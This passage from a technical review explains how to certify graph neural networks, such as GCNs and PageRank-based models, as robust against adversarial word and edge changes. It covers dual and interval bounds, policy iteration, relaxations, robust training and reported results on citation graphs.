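If $x$ is 0 or 1, one of the units outputs 1 and the margin is $m_0 + 1$. If $x = 1/2$, both units output 0 and the margin is $m_0$. With $m_0 = -0.5$, the margin is 0.5 whether or not the word is present, so the prediction is robust, but the relaxed minimum is −0.5. The proof uses the flips that are best for one fixed $\Omega$, and those flips need not attain the minimum of the whole program.

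The error can leave more nodes undecided, but it does not invalidate any certificate. Allowing fractional flips can only lower the minimum, so a positive bound still proves robustness. A witness of non-robustness contains only whole flips, and they must change the prediction when the exact network is run on them.

### From scores to a witness

The set $P$ is also the candidate witness. Zügner and Günnemann flip these entries and run the exact GCN on the result. The candidate is admissible because its attributes remain binary and the selection respects both budgets.

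In the example, flips $a$ and $b$ tie, and either will do. Taking $a$ gives the following results for three values of the clean margin:

| Clean margin $m_0$ | Lower bound $m_0 - 4/3$ | Exact margin after flip $a$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.167 | 0.5 | Robust |
| 1.2 | −0.133 | 0.2 | Undecided |
| 0.9 | −0.433 | −0.1 | Non-robust |

At $m_0 = 1.2$ the prediction is robust, because the true worst-case margin is 0.2, but the bound is too loose to prove it. The same is true of every clean margin above 1 and up to 4/3. In this example one could try all three flips. On a real graph, an exact verifier such as that of Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska can determine whether such a node's prediction is robust, given enough time.

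A node can also end up undecided when a witness does exist, because the scores measure effects on the linear function and may rank the flips wrongly. In an example with the same margin and starting inputs, $a$ raises $z_1$ by 1.5, $b$ raises $z_2$ by 1.5, and a flip $e$, which replaces $c$, raises both inputs by 1. Each input now ranges from −1 to 0.5, and the upper edge is $(z+1)/3$. Flips $a$ and $b$ score 0.5 each, while $e$ scores 1/3 on each unit, or 2/3 in total, so the method picks $e$. In the exact network, $e$ has no effect because it only raises both inputs to zero. With $m_0 = 0.4$, flip $a$ would have given a margin of −0.1, but the method tries $e$, gets 0.4 and finds no witness. The lower bound is 0.4 − 0.667 = −0.267, so it finds no proof of robustness either. Running the exact network on the runners-up as well would have found a witness with little extra computation.

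### How many nodes the method settled in 2019

Zügner and Günnemann tested GCNs with one hidden layer of 32 units on Cora-ML, Citeseer and PubMed. They used 10% of the nodes as labelled training data and set the local budget to 1% of the attributes. At $Q = 12$ with standard training, about a quarter of the Cora-ML nodes and two thirds of the Citeseer nodes had witnesses. PubMed had the smallest share of provably robust nodes, at 15%.

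These results are several years old and describe one small architecture. The witness counts are probably too low because of the fault that Chen and colleagues found in the code.

Neither the dual value nor the exact margin of the constructed perturbation can be further from the true worst case than the gap between them. With optimised $\Omega$, this gap was zero for most nodes, so the method had found the exact worst case for those nodes, though it cannot guarantee this in general. The default $\Omega$ gave larger gaps, but they were still small for most nodes.

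Using the default also lowered the largest global budget at which a node was provably robust, by an average of 0.54 word changes on Cora-ML, 0.18 on Citeseer and 2.3 on PubMed. Zügner and Günnemann call the difference negligible and used the default in all their later experiments. Their description seems fair for Cora-ML and Citeseer, but on PubMed the average fell to 5.8, so the loss of 2.3 is more than a quarter of the average with the optimised bound.

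Some kinds of node were much more robust than others. For almost all Cora-ML nodes certified as robust to 50 or more changes, the network gave at least 80% of the papers within two hops the same class. To change the prediction for such a node, an attacker has to overcome the influence of many papers with the same class. Nodes with a medium number of neighbours tended to be the most robust. Zügner and Günnemann suggest that this is because a node with few neighbours depends heavily on each one, while a node with many gives the attacker more places to make changes. Labelled nodes were also more robust on average than unlabelled ones.

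### Training the network to have larger bounds

The dual value and the ranges $R$ and $S$ are differentiable with respect to the network's weights, so one can train the network to increase its lower bounds. Wong and Kolter had done this for ordinary networks by replacing the logits in the cross-entropy loss with the bounds. Zügner and Günnemann tested that version too, but they objected that cross-entropy always falls as the margin grows, so the network learns to be extremely confident even under the worst perturbation.

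They proposed a hinge loss, which stops rewarding the network once the bound reaches a chosen margin $M$. If $g_y(t)$ is the lower bound for node $t$ against rival $y$, the loss is

$$\hat{\mathcal L}_M(t) = \sum_{y \ne y^*} \max\{0,\; M - g_y(t)\}.$$

With $M = 0.41$, a bound of 0.167 adds 0.243 to the loss even though the node is provably robust against that rival. Bounds of 3 and 30 add nothing.

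For labelled nodes, they added the hinge loss to the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the exact network, so that the network still learned to classify correctly. They set the margin $M$ to $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$, at which the correct class is nine times as probable as the rival even in the worst case. For unlabelled nodes, whose correct class is unknown, they applied only the hinge loss and used the network's current prediction as the reference. Since that prediction may be wrong, they used a much smaller margin, $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, or odds of 1.5 to 1. They trained on the labelled nodes until the loss stopped improving, then continued with all nodes.

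Training for $Q = 12$ had a large effect on the share of nodes they could prove robust at that budget:

| Training | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy | 17% | 54% | 15% |
| Robust cross-entropy | 58% | 77% | 62% |
| Robust hinge loss, labelled nodes only | 54% | 74% | 62% |
| Robust hinge loss, all nodes | 76% | 91% | 63% |

Including the unlabelled nodes raised the share by 22 percentage points on Citeseer and 17 on Cora-ML, but by only one on PubMed. The hinge loss was not always best at larger budgets. On Cora-ML, the largest provably safe budget averaged 38.6 changes after robust cross-entropy training, 35.6 after hinge training on all nodes, and 16.4 after standard training.

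Robust training lowered accuracy only slightly. With hinge training on all nodes, accuracy on unlabelled papers stayed at 83% on Cora-ML and 86% on PubMed, and rose from 67% to 68% on Citeseer. The only large drop was on PubMed's labelled papers, from 99% to 90%. Zügner and Günnemann read this as a sign of less overfitting, since accuracy on the unlabelled papers did not fall. Training for a larger budget lowered accuracy somewhat more. On Citeseer, raising $Q$ from 12 to 48 cut accuracy from 99% to 87% on the training nodes and from 68% to 66% on the test nodes.

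A higher certified share does not by itself prove that the networks became more robust. Training directly on the bound could have certified previously undecided nodes by tightening the bound, without changing their true worst-case margins. The nodes that had witnesses under standard training show that a tighter bound is not the whole explanation. If such a node has a robustness certificate after training on the bound, its true worst-case margin must have changed sign.

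Zügner and Günnemann report that many nodes went from non-robust to robust after retraining. On Citeseer, about two thirds of the nodes had witnesses before retraining and only 24% lacked a robustness certificate afterwards, so at least about 40% of all nodes must have made this change. The same arithmetic gives at least 16% on Cora-ML. The old witnesses remain valid for the old weights, but they must be tested on the retrained network before they can prove anything about it.

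For the robust Citeseer model, an attack with at most 12 changes is proven harmless only for the 76% of nodes with certificates. The other 24% are either non-robust or undecided, so the 2019 paper overstates its result when it concludes that such an attack can do no harm to the model.

### Passing bounds forward through the network

The dual calculation works backwards from the logits to the words, whereas abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, works forwards. It starts with a simple set containing every possible input and computes, layer by layer, a set containing every possible output. If the margin is positive everywhere in the final set, the prediction is robust.

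In 2020, Liu, Peng and colleagues applied this to GCNs in *Abstract Interpretation Based Robustness Certification for Graph Convolutional Networks*, using intervals as the sets. They start from the first layer's outputs because intervals on the attributes would be useless. Each word can be 0 or 1, and the interval from 0 to 1 allows the attacker to change every word at once. They compute how much each possible flip changes a hidden unit's input and add up the largest changes that the budget allows, much as Zügner and Günnemann do for $R$ and $S$. A faster variant multiplies the largest change by the budget.

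From there on, each layer needs only a pair of sums. If the inputs $h_i$ to a layer lie between $s_i$ and $t_i$, the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i h_i$ lies between

$$\sum_i \big([w_i]_+ s_i - [w_i]_- t_i\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i \big([w_i]_+ t_i - [w_i]_- s_i\big).$$

A ReLU then sets any negative endpoint to zero. A few matrix multiplications compute the endpoints for all nodes in the graph at once, without slicing out each target's neighbourhood.

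Intervals are faster to compute but give looser bounds. In the example with flips $a$, $b$ and $c$, each hidden unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so intervals give a lower bound of $m_0 - 2$. The true minimum is $m_0 - 1$, and the dual gives $m_0 - 4/3$. Intervals bound each unit separately, which ignores that a single flip can't raise both. They would leave the node with $m_0 = 1.5$ undecided, although the dual proves it robust.

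Liu, Peng and colleagues compared their more precise variant with the 2019 method on the same trained networks. They used a single budget for both the local and the global limit, and a first hidden layer of only 8 units, so their figures for the 2019 method differ from the original ones.

| Graph | Average largest certified budget, 2019 method | Same, intervals | Average time, 2019 method | Same, intervals |
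|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 16.82 | 7.26 | 24.4 s | under 1 s |
| Citeseer | 6.75 | 3.79 | 16.5 s | 1 s |
| PubMed | 9.65 | 5.78 | 89.7 s | 6 s |

The times are for certifying all the nodes of a graph, averaged over different budgets. The interval method was 15 to 24 times faster than the 2019 method but could certify robustness to only about half as many changes. At small budgets the two methods certified almost the same number of nodes, and the difference grew with the budget. The interval method's running time hardly changed with the budget, while the 2019 method's tended to increase. Since a proof by intervals is as valid as any other, one could run the interval method first and use the dual only for the nodes it fails to certify.

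Intervals cannot prove non-robustness. The final interval for the margin contains the margins of all admissible graphs, including the clean graph. The clean margin is positive when the reference is the predicted class, so the upper end of the interval is also positive. A negative lower end may come from combinations of hidden values that no altered graph can produce. For example, when $m_0 = 1.5$, the interval runs from −0.5 to 1.5, but no single flip brings the margin below 0.5.

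Chen and colleagues' 2024 method uses polyhedra, sets bounded by flat faces. It bounds each unit's output from below and above with two linear expressions in the previous layer's values, rather than with two numbers. Substituting these expressions layer by layer gives a linear lower bound on the margin in terms of the words. The substitution keeps track of which units a flip affects. In the example, if the triangle's upper edge serves as the upper expression, the bound is again $m_0 - 4/3$, whereas intervals give $m_0 - 2$.

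The upper bound of the polyhedra method is based on concrete counterexamples. Chen and colleagues construct an admissible set of flips and run the exact GCN on the altered graph, so a negative result proves that the prediction is not robust. The upper end of an abstract set would not prove this, for the same reason as with intervals.

They report tighter bounds and shorter running times than the 2019 method, and training with their bounds made networks even more robust. Part of any advantage over the original 2019 code comes from a fault in that code, so the repaired code is the fairer baseline. Chen, Marussy and colleagues (2026) have since published the work in the journal *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*.

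Newer tools of this kind mostly deal with real-valued attributes. Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff verify GCNs when both the node attributes and the edges are uncertain. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) presents GNNV, a verifier for networks that also take edge features as input. Its experiments include predicting power flows and cascading failures on electricity grids, and classifying whole graphs. GNNV represents the possible values with star sets, each defined by a centre, a list of directions and linear limits on how far to move along them.

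GNNV's attack model lets each node attribute shift by up to a fixed tolerance, which suits a measured voltage or load but not a word that is either present or absent. The model also doesn't limit how many attributes can shift at once. GNNV's certificates therefore cover different attacks from those for citation graphs, where the attacker can add or remove only a few words.

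## Finding edge changes in PageRank-based models

In the same year that Zügner and Günnemann published their method for word changes, which keeps every edge fixed, Bojchevski and Günnemann published one that lets the attacker add and delete edges but keeps the attributes fixed. Their method works only for models that score each node from its own attributes and then average the scores over the graph in one linear step. When the only budgets are local, it finds the exact worst case, so every prediction gets either a robustness certificate or a witness, except in a tie.

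### A margin that is linear in PageRank

Imagine a walker who moves around the graph. At each step he follows a random outgoing link with probability $\alpha$, the damping factor, and otherwise jumps back to a fixed starting node $t$. The personalized PageRank vector of $t$, written $\pi(t)$, gives the share of time he spends at each node in the long run:

$$\pi(t)^\top = (1-\alpha)\, e_t^\top \big(I - \alpha D^{-1}A\big)^{-1}.$$

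Here $D$ is the diagonal matrix of out-degrees, and $e_t$ has a 1 for node $t$ and zeros elsewhere. The slides of a later talk, *Provably Robust Machine Learning on Graphs* (Bojchevski, 2021), use $\alpha$ for the probability of jumping back, so a high $\alpha$ there corresponds to a low $\alpha$ here.

Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann built a GNN on this idea in 2019 and named it PPNP, for personalized propagation of neural predictions. An ordinary neural network first turns each node's own attributes into a row of logits, ignoring the edges. These rows form a matrix $H$, and the model then averages them with PageRank-like weights. Bojchevski and Günnemann certify a variant, π-PPNP, whose weights are exactly the personalized PageRank scores. They report that it predicts about as well as the original. Its margin against a rival class $y$ is

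$$m_y(t) = \pi(t)^\top h, \qquad h = H_{:,y^*} - H_{:,y}.$$

The entry $h_v$ is the logit difference at node $v$, before any averaging. Since the PageRank scores are non-negative and sum to 1, the margin is a weighted average of the logit differences. Changing an edge alters the weights but not $h$. To flip the prediction, the attacker has to shift weight towards nodes whose own attributes favour the rival class.

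Suppose that $t$ links to $a$ and $b$, each of which links only to itself, and that $\alpha = 0.85$. The logit differences are 0.2 at $t$, 1 at $a$ and −0.6 at $b$. The walker spends 15% of his time at $t$ and splits the rest equally between $a$ and $b$, so the margin is

$$0.15(0.2) + 0.425(1) + 0.425(-0.6) = 0.2.$$

If the attacker deletes the link from $t$ to $a$, the walker spends 85% of its time at $b$. The margin becomes 0.03 − 0.51 = −0.48, and the prediction flips.

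The same method covers two older techniques that differ only in $H$. In label propagation, $H$ holds the known labels of the training nodes, and in feature propagation, it holds the scores from a linear classifier. The method does not cover GCNs, which apply a ReLU between rounds of averaging. Two of the three reviewers of Bojchevski and Günnemann raised this limitation, and one thought the method would be very hard to extend beyond PPNP.

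### Edge choices as a decision process

The fragile edges, which the attacker can switch on or off, can also represent links that may or may not exist. A robustness certificate then proves that the prediction is the same either way, as long as the changes stay within the budgets.

Fercoq, Akian and colleagues (2010) had already studied a similar problem in search-engine optimisation. In *Ergodic Control and Polyhedral approaches to PageRank Optimization*, a webmaster decides which optional links to put on her pages so that visitors most often reach the pages that earn money. They treated this as a Markov decision process, in which a system moves at random between states. In each state, a decision-maker chooses an action that sets the probabilities of the next move. Each visit to a state brings a reward, and the decision-maker tries to collect as much reward as possible.

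For a certificate, the states are the nodes, and an action at node $v$ is a choice of which fragile edges starting at $v$ to flip. The reward for visiting $v$ is $r_v = -h_v$, which is highest at the nodes that most favour the rival class. Maximising the average reward therefore minimises the margin. A node with 20 fragile edges has $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible actions before any budget applies, but the algorithm does not have to list them.

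### Policy iteration line by line

A policy fixes one action for every node, which amounts to choosing one altered graph. Policy iteration evaluates the current graph, improves the choice at every node, and repeats until nothing changes. Bojchevski and Günnemann's version has these steps:

1. Start with any set $W$ of fragile edges to flip, for example the empty set.
2. Flip the edges in $W$ and solve the linear equations $(I - \alpha D^{-1}A)\,x = r$ on the resulting graph. The value $x_v$ is the total reward that a walker starting at $v$ expects to collect before his next jump back. The margin of $v$ is $-(1-\alpha)x_v$.
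3. Give each fragile edge from $i$ to $j$ the score
$$\ell_{ij} = \pm\Big(x_j - \frac{x_i - r_i}{\alpha}\Big),$$
with a plus sign if the clean graph lacks the edge and a minus sign if it has it. The fraction equals the average of $x$ over the nodes that $i$ currently links to. Adding an edge therefore scores well if it leads somewhere better than this average, and deleting one scores well if it leads somewhere worse.
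4. At each node $v$, keep the $b_v$ edges with the highest positive scores, or fewer if fewer are positive. Together these edges form the new $W$.
5. If $W$ is the same as before, stop and return the graph. Otherwise go back to step 2.

In the example, the attacker can delete the link from $t$ to $a$ or add one from $a$ to $b$, with a local budget of one change at each node. The other links are fixed. The rewards are −0.2 at $t$, −1 at $a$ and 0.6 at $b$.

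| Round | Graph evaluated | $x_t$ | $x_a$ | $x_b$ | Score for deleting $t\to a$ | Score for adding $a\to b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | −1.333 | −6.667 | 4 | 5.333 | 10.667 |
| 2 | Both edges flipped | 3.2 | 1.217 | 4 | 2.783 | 1.391 |

Both scores are positive in the first round, so the algorithm flips both edges. They are still positive in the second round, so it stops. The margin of $t$ is now −0.15 × 3.2 = −0.48.

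### Why the result is exact

Step 4's greedy choice maximizes the sum of $x_j - \lambda_i$ over the links from $i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the current average of $x$ over the nodes that $i$ links to. Starting from the clean links, each flip changes this sum by $\ell_{ij}$, so choosing the flips with the highest positive scores gives the largest sum that the local budget permits. The sum is zero for the current links. A positive sum means that the new links have a higher average than $\lambda_i$, so the change is an improvement. If the largest sum is zero, no permitted set of links has a higher average.

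When the algorithm stops, every node therefore satisfies

$$x_i = r_i + \alpha \max_{S} \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S} x_j,$$

where $S$ ranges over the sets of links that the attacker can give node $i$. Because $\alpha$ is below 1, this system has only one solution, and no other admissible graph gives a higher $x$ at any node. The value $-(1-\alpha)x_t$ is then the true worst-case margin against the chosen rival. If it is negative, the graph that produced it is a witness. No relaxation separates the bound from the attack, as it does in the word-change method.

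The average is undefined if the attacker deletes all of a node's links. In their experiments, Bojchevski and Günnemann prevent this by not letting the attacker delete the edges of a spanning tree, a minimal set of edges that connects the whole graph.

The argument also requires the algorithm to stop. For the related problem of raising one page's PageRank, *PageRank Optimization by Edge Selection* (Csáji, Jungers and Blondel, 2009) proves that policy iteration ends after finitely many rounds with an optimal set of links. Bojchevski and Günnemann say that their algorithm runs in polynomial time, citing *Policy Iteration is well suited to optimize PageRank* (Hollanders, Delvenne and Jungers, 2011), but that paper only conjectures a polynomial number of rounds and proves it in particular cases. Still, policy iteration needs no more rounds to reach a given error than value iteration, a related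 method that shrinks its error by at least the factor $\alpha$ in each round. With $\alpha = 0.85$, 100 rounds cut the error by a factor of more than ten million, whatever the size of the graph.

In practice the algorithm needs far fewer rounds. In Bojchevski and Günnemann's experiments on Cora-ML and Citeseer, with up to about 10,000 fragile edges, it finished in one to five rounds and took 0.38 to 5 seconds.

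Adding a link may be harder for an attacker than deleting one. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) extends existing graph certificates, including this one, to give additions and deletions separate weights. Choosing the best changes at a node is then a small knapsack problem. For each combination of $i$ additions and $j$ deletions whose total weight is within the attacker's limit, one takes the $i$ best additions and the $j$ best deletions, then keeps the combination with the highest total value.

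### One altered graph for each pair of classes

The algorithm does not use the target node. Its rewards depend on the reference class and the rival, and the final graph maximizes $x$ for every node at once. A single run therefore finds the worst case for all nodes with the same predicted class and the same rival.

In the example, $a$ has the same predicted class as $t$, with a margin of 1 on the clean graph. The altered graph lowers this margin to −0.15 × 1.217 = −0.183, which proves that the prediction for $a$ is not robust either. The model predicts the other class for $b$, so checking $b$ requires a run with the rewards reversed.

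The algorithm runs once for each ordered pair of classes. The PageRank scores computed on each altered graph then give the worst-case margins for all nodes.

### How much a local budget allows

A witness found this way can contain changes throughout the graph. Adding the link from $a$ to $b$ has no effect on $t$ once $t$ no longer links to $a$, but the algorithm adds it because it improves the attack on $a$. Undoing the changes one at a time, as described earlier, would reduce the witness against $t$ to a single deletion.

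On a real graph the witness may still need a large number of changes after this pruning. The experiments set the local budget of a node with $d_v$ outgoing links to

$$b_v = \max(d_v - 11 + s,\; 0),$$

where $s$ is the attack strength. At $s = 1$, the attacker can change a link only at nodes with at least 11 links. At $s = 10$, he can make $d_v - 1$ changes at every node. Bojchevski and Günnemann's version of Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes and 10,138 edges after preprocessing, so at this strength the local budgets add up to 7,328 changes. A verdict of "non-robust" against an attacker who could rewrite most of the citations in the graph is correct but says little about a realistic attacker. It becomes more informative if the pruned witness turns out to be small. A robustness certificate at the same setting is correspondingly strong.

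### Why a global budget makes the problem hard

With only local budgets, changes at one node don't reduce the number allowed at another. A global budget limits the total number of changes, so the best ones depend on the target, and one graph may no longer give the worst case for every node. If the attacker in the example can change only one edge in total, deleting the link from $t$ to $a$ is the best attack on $t$, but it leaves $a$'s margin at 1. Adding the link from $a$ to $b$ instead flips both predictions, with a margin of about −0.303 for $t$.

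Bojchevski and Günnemann prove hardness using the Link Building problem, which asks which $k$ pages should add a link to a given page to raise its PageRank the most. This problem is W[1]-hard, which under a standard conjecture rules out any algorithm whose running time is a polynomial in the size of the graph times a factor that depends only on $k$. A small budget therefore doesn't make the problem easy in general. Unless P = NP, the problem also has no fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, an algorithm that gets within any chosen relative error $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in time polynomial in the size of the graph and $1/\varepsilon$.

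In Link Building, the walker restarts at a random page, but in a certificate for $t$, he restarts at $t$. The problem is still hard, because if $t$ has fixed links to all other nodes and none of them links back, a walker who restarts at $t$ moves to a random other node next, unless he restarts again first.

### A linear program for both budgets

Since an efficient exact method is out of reach, Bojchevski and Günnemann compute a lower bound on the margin. They first build an auxiliary graph with an extra node $v_{ij}$ for each fragile edge from $i$ to $j$. Let $d_i$ be the number of fixed and fragile edges starting at $i$, whether or not they are on. From $i$, the walker picks one of these $d_i$ edges at random. If he picks a fragile one, he moves to its extra node, where the attacker has two possible actions:

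- "On" sends him to $j$ with probability $\alpha$, for no reward. Otherwise his walk ends.
- "Off" sends him back to $i$ with certainty, for a reward of $-r_i$.

After "off", the walker collects $r_i$ again at node $i$, which cancels the $-r_i$, and then picks an edge again. He eventually leaves by one of the edges that are on, each with equal probability, as if the others did not exist. (The caption of the paper's diagram swaps the two actions, but its text and equations match this description.) The attacker now makes one binary choice per fragile edge instead of choosing among exponentially many sets of edges.

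A decision process of this size has a manageable linear program. Its variables are $x_v$, the expected number of visits to node $v$ multiplied by $1-\alpha$, and $x^0_{ij}$ and $x^1_{ij}$, the same quantity for visits to $v_{ij}$ with the edge off and on. These variables differ from the values $x_v$ in policy iteration. The program is

$$\max\; \sum_v r_v x_v - \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal F} r_i x^0_{ij}$$

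subject to

$$x_v = (1-\alpha)z_v + \alpha\!\!\sum_{(i,v)\in E_f}\!\frac{x_i}{d_i} + \alpha\!\!\sum_{(j,v)\in\mathcal F}\! x^1_{jv} + \!\!\sum_{(v,k)\in\mathcal F}\! x^0_{vk}, \qquad x^0_{ij}+x^1_{ij} = \frac{x_i}{d_i},$$

with all variables non-negative and $z_v$ equal to 1 for the target and 0 for every other node. The first constraint counts arrivals at $v$ from restarts, fixed edges, fragile edges that are on, and returns from edges that are off.

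The local budget is easy to add to this program. Let $c_{ij}$ be the visits that pass through a changed edge, given by $x^0_{ij}$ if the clean graph has the edge and $x^1_{ij}$ if it doesn't. Each flipped edge at $v$ contributes $x_v/d_v$, so the constraint $\sum_j c_{vj} \le b_v x_v/d_v$ allows at most $b_v$ flips at $v$.

Counting flips across different nodes is harder because a flip at a frequently visited node contributes more visits than one at a rarely visited node. Counting each flip as 1 would require dividing $c_{ij}$ by $x_i/d_i$, and $x_i$ is itself a variable. Bojchevski and Günnemann introduce a counter for every fragile edge and force it to the right value by requiring certain products of two variables to be zero. This gives an exact but non-convex quadratic program.

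To make it solvable, they apply the Reformulation Linearization Technique, which replaces products of variables by linear inequalities. All the quadratic constraints and counters then collapse into one linear constraint:

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal F} c_{ij}\,\frac{d_i}{\bar x_i} \le B.$$

The constant $\bar x_i$ is an upper bound on $x_i$. A flipped edge now counts as $x_i/\bar x_i$, which is at most 1, so the attacker may get more changes than the budget allows. The optimal value of the relaxed program is therefore at least the attacker's best reward, and the negative of that value is a lower bound on the worst-case margin.

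### When the bound is negative

Suppose $t$ also links to a node $c$, which has the same logit difference as $a$ and links only to itself. The clean margin rises to 0.427. The attacker can delete the link to $a$ or the link to $c$, but not both, because the local budget is two and the global budget is one. Either deletion leaves a graph equivalent to the original example, with a margin of 0.2, so $t$ is robust.

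The relaxed program does not prove this. Visits to $t$ are highest when both links are off, which gives $\bar x_t = 0.45$. With one link off, $x_t$ is only 0.225, so that deletion counts as half a change. The program uses the rest of the budget to half-delete the second link. The relaxed walker then goes to $b$ two thirds of the time when he leaves $t$, and the bound is

$$0.15(0.2) + 0.85\big(\tfrac13 - \tfrac23\cdot 0.6\big) \approx -0.027.$$

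When policy iteration gives a negative bound, it also gives a real graph, but the relaxed solution here contains a half-deleted link. To look for a witness, Bojchevski and Günnemann apply the relaxed solution's edge choices to the graph and check whether the prediction changes. They don't give a rule for fractional edges, so one has to round them and then check the budget. Keeping the half-deleted link gives a margin of 0.2, so the prediction doesn't change. Deleting it too gives a margin of −0.48 but takes two changes, one more than the budget allows, so the node stays undecided. With a global budget of two, the program deletes both links fully, and running the exact model on the resulting graph confirms the witness.

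Policy iteration without the global budget can supply another candidate. If it finds a witness that can be pruned to at most $B$ changes and still be a witness, the pruned witness satisfies both budgets.

To find the upper bound $\bar x_v$ for each node $v$, Bojchevski and Günnemann propose running policy iteration with a reward of 1 at $v$ and 0 elsewhere. This maximises the PageRank score of $v$, not $x_v$ as they say. The score is smaller than $x_v$ whenever some of $v$'s edges are off, because $x_v$ also counts the walker's returns, so the bound can be too low. In the example, the PageRank score of $t$ is always 0.15, but $x_t$ can reach 0.45. With $\bar x_t = 0.15$ and a global budget of two, the program gives a supposed lower bound of 0.124 and certifies $t$ as robust, even though deleting both links gives −0.48.

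We can correct the bound by dividing the highest PageRank score by the smallest share of $v$'s fixed and fragile edges that can be on at once. Here that share is one third, so the corrected bound is 0.15 / (1/3) = 0.45. The paper's appendix contains a cruder bound that is valid because it uses the right relation and assumes a PageRank score of 1, the largest possible. Robustness certificates from the tighter bound are sound only if the code includes the division. Witnesses are unaffected because they are checked on the exact model.

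### Which nodes turned out to be robust

The experiments used π-PPNP with one hidden layer of 64 units, 20 training nodes per class and, unless stated otherwise, $\alpha = 0.85$. The share of robust nodes fell as the attack strength rose. Far more nodes were robust when the attacker could only delete edges than when they could also add them. This is because deleting edges can only redirect the walker to nodes that $t$ already reaches, most of which belong to the same class in a citation graph, whereas an added edge can lead directly to a node that strongly supports the rival class.

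On Cora-ML, π-PPNP was more robust than feature propagation, although their F1 scores (a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1) were nearly equal, at 0.83 and 0.82. Label propagation scored 0.73 and was much less robust than π-PPNP. Bojchevski and Günnemann's explanation is that label propagation ignores the node attributes.

Lowering the damping factor $\alpha$ made more nodes robust. Across values from 0.6 to 0.9 on Citeseer, accuracy varied by at most 0.5%, so Bojchevski and Günnemann recommend the lowest value that accuracy allows. A low $\alpha$ keeps the walker close to the target, so links matter less. In the example with two links, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.85 to 0.6 leaves the clean margin at 0.2 and raises the margin after the deletion from −0.48 to −0.28. The prediction would stay the same after the deletion only if $\alpha$ were below 0.25, and on a real graph a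 value that low might discard much of the information the citations contribute.

Neighbourhood purity, the share of nodes within two hops that have the same class as the node itself, also made a large difference to worst-case margins. Nodes with high purity had high margins, as they did for word changes.

Adding a global budget to the deletion-only attack increased the number of provably robust nodes on Cora-ML and Citeseer. On Citeseer, it helped more at attack strength 10, where local budgets alone restrict the attacker least. The global-budget results cover only 150 randomly chosen test nodes because the relaxed program depends on the target, while the local-budget results cover all test nodes. Nodes without a certificate are all non-robust under local budgets alone, but may be non-robust or undecided when the global budget is added.

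### Training on the exact worst case

Training for robustness is simpler than in the word-change method because it needs no dual program. The margin at the worst-case graph is linear in the logits $H$, and Danskin's theorem lets us treat that graph as fixed when computing the gradient. The gradient of the worst-case margin with respect to node $i$'s reference-class logit is then $i$'s PageRank score on that graph, and the gradient with respect to its rival-class logit is the negative of that score.

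Bojchevski and Günnemann trained on Citeseer against an attacker of strength 10 who could only delete edges. They tested robust cross-entropy and a hinge loss added to ordinary cross-entropy. The share of certified nodes rose at every attack strength they tested, and rose most at the trained strength, by about 13%. Because these certificates are exact, the additional nodes were certified because their worst-case margins became positive, not because the bound became tighter, which may have explained part of the gain with word changes.

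The F1 score on test nodes also rose, from 0.70 with standard training to 0.72 with robust cross-entropy and 0.73 with the hinge loss. Robust cross-entropy certified more nodes than the hinge loss. Both losses used only the labelled nodes, and Bojchevski and Günnemann left using the unlabelled ones to later work.

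## Searching for edge changes in other graph neural networks

Policy iteration does not work for a GCN, because an edge change alters the averaging weights in every layer and the ReLUs between the layers are applied to the altered averages. For a GCN, the lower bound usually comes from a relaxation and the witness from a separate search over real graphs.

### A lower bound for deleted edges

*Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) gives the first certificate for GCNs under edge changes. It covers only deletions, with at most $q$ per node and $Q$ in total. Zügner and Günnemann assume that an attacker may already have inserted edges into the given graph, so the unknown clean graph is one of those that can be reached by deleting edges within these limits. If no allowed set of deletions changes the prediction, the insertions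 didn't change it either. A witness proves that the prediction depends on the deleted edges, but not that an attacker inserted them.

An obvious relaxation would let each edge take any value from 0 to 1. But a GCN divides by the square roots of the degrees, so its weights are not convex in the edges. Zügner and Günnemann instead treat the weights $\hat A_{ij}$ themselves as variables and derive limits on them from the budgets. One such limit is

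$$0 \;\le\; \hat A_{ij} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_i-q)(d_j-q)}},$$

where $d_i$ counts node $i$ itself, as before. Further limits apply to each row and to the whole matrix.

A limit of this kind can allow weights that no graph produces. Suppose a target has two neighbours, neither of which has other links, and $q = 1$. Then $d$ is 3 for the target and 2 for each neighbour, so the limit allows each edge's weight to rise to $1/\sqrt{2\cdot 1} \approx 0.707$. But each neighbour's only link is to the target, and deleting that link makes its weight zero. The largest weight that a deletion can produce is $1/\sqrt{2\cdot 2} = 0.5$, when the target loses its other neighbour.

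For a two-layer GCN without biases, the margin is

$$m_y = \sum_u \hat A_{tu}\, z_u, \qquad z_u = \sum_j w_j h_{uj},$$

where $h_{uj}$ is the output of hidden unit $j$ at node $u$, and $w_j$ is that unit's learned weight for the reference class minus its weight for the rival. A linear relaxation handles the ReLUs, as it did for word changes. That leaves products of two variables, $\hat A_{tu}$ and $z_u$, and the same deletions affect both. This is a jointly constrained bilinear program.

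A standard way to relax a product $xz$ uses the ranges of its factors. If $x$ lies between $\underline x$ and $\bar x$, and $z$ between $\underline z$ and $\bar z$, then

$$xz \ge \underline x z + \underline z x - \underline x\,\underline z \quad\text{and}\quad xz \ge \bar x z + \bar z x - \bar x\,\bar z.$$

These inequalities are loose when the ranges are wide. Branch-and-bound splits a range into two narrower ones, solves a linear program for each, and takes the lower result as the bound. It splits again wherever the bound is still too low.

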